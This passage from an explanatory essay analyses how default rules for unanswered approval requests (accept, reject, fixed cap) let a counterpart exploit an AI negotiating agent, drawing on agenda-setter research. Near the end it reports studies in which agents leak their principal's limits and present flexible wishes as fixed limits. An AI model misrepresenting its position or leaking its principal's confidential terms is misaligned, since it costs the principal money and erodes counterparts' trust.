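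The proposals in Oregon weren't really final, either. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 put the same budget to the voters again and 3 asked for more. Only 10 cut it by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that some voters gave in, or turned out for the first time, as the schools came closer to closing. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that a setter who can keep making proposals to a legislature may get her favourite outcome whatever the first fallback was. That result probably doesn't apply to a single buyer, because she can reject any step that leaves her worse off, whereas a legislature's majority can change from one vote to the next.

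Later research on Oregon mostly supports the main finding. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, studied votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used low fallbacks to get more money than the median voter wanted. The best test came in 1987, when Oregon raised the fallback to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter?*, studied the four years under this "safety net" and found that it sharply limited the use of the fallback as a threat.

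### One final offer under each rule

Suppose the van's seller makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows which rule the buyer has chosen.

Start with default-accept and a loose cap of $22,000, which she set so that the agent wouldn't lose a van over a few hundred dollars. If the seller asks for $20,000, the sale goes through whether she answers or not, and he gains $4,000. If he asks for $22,000, she refuses when she answers, but the sale goes through when she doesn't, and he gains $6,000. With a chance a that she answers, the higher price is better for him when

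6,000 × (1 − a) > 4,000,

that is, when she answers less than a third of the time.

| Cap under default-accept | Asking the cap pays if she answers less than | Her average loss if she answers 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Never | $0 |
| $21,000 | 20% | $900 |
| $22,000 | 33% | $1,800 |
| $24,000 | 50% | $3,600 |

A high average answer rate doesn't protect the principal much, because the seller chooses when to make the offer. A principal who answers 90% of her messages may answer almost none on a plane. The seller can tell from her agent's slow replies that she is unavailable, or he can ask when she will be back.

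An undo window helps only if cancelling is cheap. If cancelling costs her $2,000 and the seller keeps the money, he is paid even when she catches the overcharge, and asking for $22,000 is worthwhile for him if the chance that she returns in time is below 50%. Uncertainty also gives the seller more reason to ask for the cap. If he knows only that there is a 70% chance that her customer has renewed, he may lose the sale when she answers even if he asks for $20,000, so he has less to lose by asking for more. With no undo window, asking for the cap is then worthwhile if the chance that she answers is below about 42%, up from 33%.

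Under default-reject, the seller keeps his van if the buyer doesn't answer. Asking $20,000 is worth $4,000 × a to him, where a is her chance of answering, so raising a from 20% to 90% is worth $2,800. He has good reason to keep the offer open, telephone her office and send the facts she needs to decide quickly. He still asks for her full value, because the rule doesn't stop him, but he can't get more.

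The seller cares less about the buyer's answer if he has other buyers, and he may not care at all if the fallback hurts only her. Suppose a lapse in the restaurant owner's supply contract would cost him $3,000 in lost business and the supplier nothing. Splitting that $3,000 evenly raises the price of renewal by $1,500, and a supplier who makes a final offer can add the whole $3,000. The supplier may even prefer to send the new terms while the owner is in hospital, because the owner will pay more if he comes back to an empty cellar.

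If the agent has a fixed limit and needs no approval, a seller who learns that it may pay up to $18,500 asks for $18,500, though he would have taken $16,000. This is worse for the buyer than the even split. It is still better for her than the other two results, because her limit is below what the van is worth to her.

### Whether AI counterparts would do this

These calculations assume a seller who learns the rule and reasons through its implications. Liu also ran the disclosure test with two small language models in place of the rule-based agent. The comparison covered cases where a model reached a deal both with and without the sentence stating its limit, and hadn't already revealed the limit. In those cases, the model's share of the available gain was about 30 percentage points lower with the sentence. But the counterpart was still the same script, and a language model in that role might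 not have used the limit.

None of the experiments described here changes the default rule and measures how the counterpart's offers respond, and there may be no such experiment yet. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, both sides always got nothing if they failed to agree. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) varies the stakes, each side's patience, what the players know and the number of rounds in its bargaining games, but its list of settings doesn't include what the players get without a deal. Researchers could test the effect directly with few resources by pairing a seller's agent with the same buyer under three announced default rules, leaving some of the agent's offers unanswered, and comparing the prices it asks for.

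### Hiding the rule or varying it

If the seller doesn't know the rule, he can't aim his offer at it. But language models don't reliably keep secrets. Across the 17 models that Liu tested, agents disclosed the principal's limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, and the price at which they could accept without asking in up to 20%. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* adds that an agent can keep the number secret and still signal a weak position, or concede in a document what it withheld in conversation.

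The principal can avoid some of this by leaving the default out of the model's instructions, so that the model can't disclose it. Ordinary code can apply the default when the response window closes.

The agent's behaviour may still reveal the rule. A "pending_approval" message shows that a person has to decide, and instant replies to low offers suggest an automatic threshold like eBay's. A seller who deals with the same firm every week will soon notice what happens when nobody answers. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, extended Romer and Rosenthal's model to a setter who alone knows what follows a refusal, and pointed out that the setter's proposal can reveal this information. Similarly, if the buyer's agent suddenly offers $500 more for an answer within the hour, the seller can guess that silence would hurt the buyer.

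A tight cap works even if the seller knows about it. Under default-accept, he gains nothing from her silence if the cap is no higher than the price she would approve herself. The cap on the van should therefore be $20,000 at most, and lower if she isn't sure what the van is worth to her. However, she will lose the deal whenever a fair price is above the cap and the AI can't reach her.

She could also make the rule unpredictable. Suppose she answers 20% of the time, and when she doesn't, the software accepts a randomly chosen half of the offers up to $22,000. Asking for $22,000 is then worth $2,400 to the seller, no more than asking for $20,000. But she loses half of the good deals that arrive while she is away.

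It costs her less if the software accepts less often as the price rises. If she is certain not to answer, the software could accept any price up to $17,500, three quarters of offers at $18,000, and three eighths at $20,000. A seller who would take $16,000 expects an average gain of $1,500 from offering any of these three prices, so making acceptance slightly less likely at the higher two makes $17,500 his best offer. A seller who needs more than $17,500 still has some chance of a sale, which a hard cap at that price would rule out. The software must make this random choice only once per deal, because a seller who can repeat his offer will do so until it is accepted.

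### Changing what silence costs

The principal can choose a default under which her silence does little harm, instead of hiding the default. Rejecting by default usually works this way for a new purchase, but for the restaurant's wine it makes silence expensive. If letting the owner's agent extend the old contract by a month reduces the cost of the owner's silence from $3,000 to $500, the supplier can add only $500 to its final offer. Oregon's safety net worked in much the same way, and its effect suggests that the owner would pay less even in years when he answers on time.

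The parties could also agree on the same rule for both sides, for example that either loses $1,000 if it misses a deadline. If silence costs both the same, Nash's price stays at $18,000. But the same loss can hurt one side more than the other, and a dealer with staff on duty all night will miss fewer deadlines than a woman who runs a small business and flies a lot.

Symmetry also doesn't help against a final offer. If each side loses $1,000 when they fail to reach a deal for any reason, a seller who makes the last offer can ask for just under $21,000, and the buyer does better to pay than to refuse. Two sides that want a symmetrical rule should give each other equal time to answer and leave out the penalties.

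### When it helps to be known for not answering

So far the seller has gained from knowing the rule, but the seller's knowledge can also help the buyer. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a negotiator can become stronger by giving up the power to concede, if the other side can see that the power is gone. One way to give it up is to send an agent with instructions that are hard to change.

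Suppose the buyer's agent may pay up to $17,000 for the van, anything more needs her approval, and the deal ends if she doesn't answer. The agent tells the seller all of this before it makes an offer. The seller can take $17,000 now and gain $1,000, or ask for $20,000, which is worth $4,000 × a to him, where a is the chance that she answers. If a is less than a quarter, he should take the $17,000. For example, if she is on a flight and has a one in ten chance of seeing the message, holding out is worth only $400 to him. He should sell now, and she gets the van for $1,000 less than the even split.

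Her absence therefore helps her under this rule but hurts her under default-accept with a loose cap. The rule works because the agent ends the talks automatically, so the seller has to take the threat to leave seriously. In Rubinstein's model, by contrast, a buyer who could get an equally good van elsewhere for $19,000 gains nothing by threatening to leave, because both sides know she would do better to stay and bargain.

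He also has to believe the claim, which he may have heard before. Pan and colleagues found that agents sometimes present a flexible wish as a fixed limit. The more agents do this, the less reason he has to believe one who is telling the truth. A signed mandate for $17,000 would be better evidence than the agent's word, although the buyer could have signed a second one for $19,000 and withheld it.

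A seller can also commit himself. If his agent may not go below $19,000 and also treats silence as a refusal, the two programs will end the talks within seconds without a deal, and their owners will miss out on $4,000 they could have shared. The buyer runs a smaller risk of the same kind even when the seller has made no such commitment. If he can't go below $17,500, she loses a van she would happily have bought for $18,000 because of her $17,000 limit.
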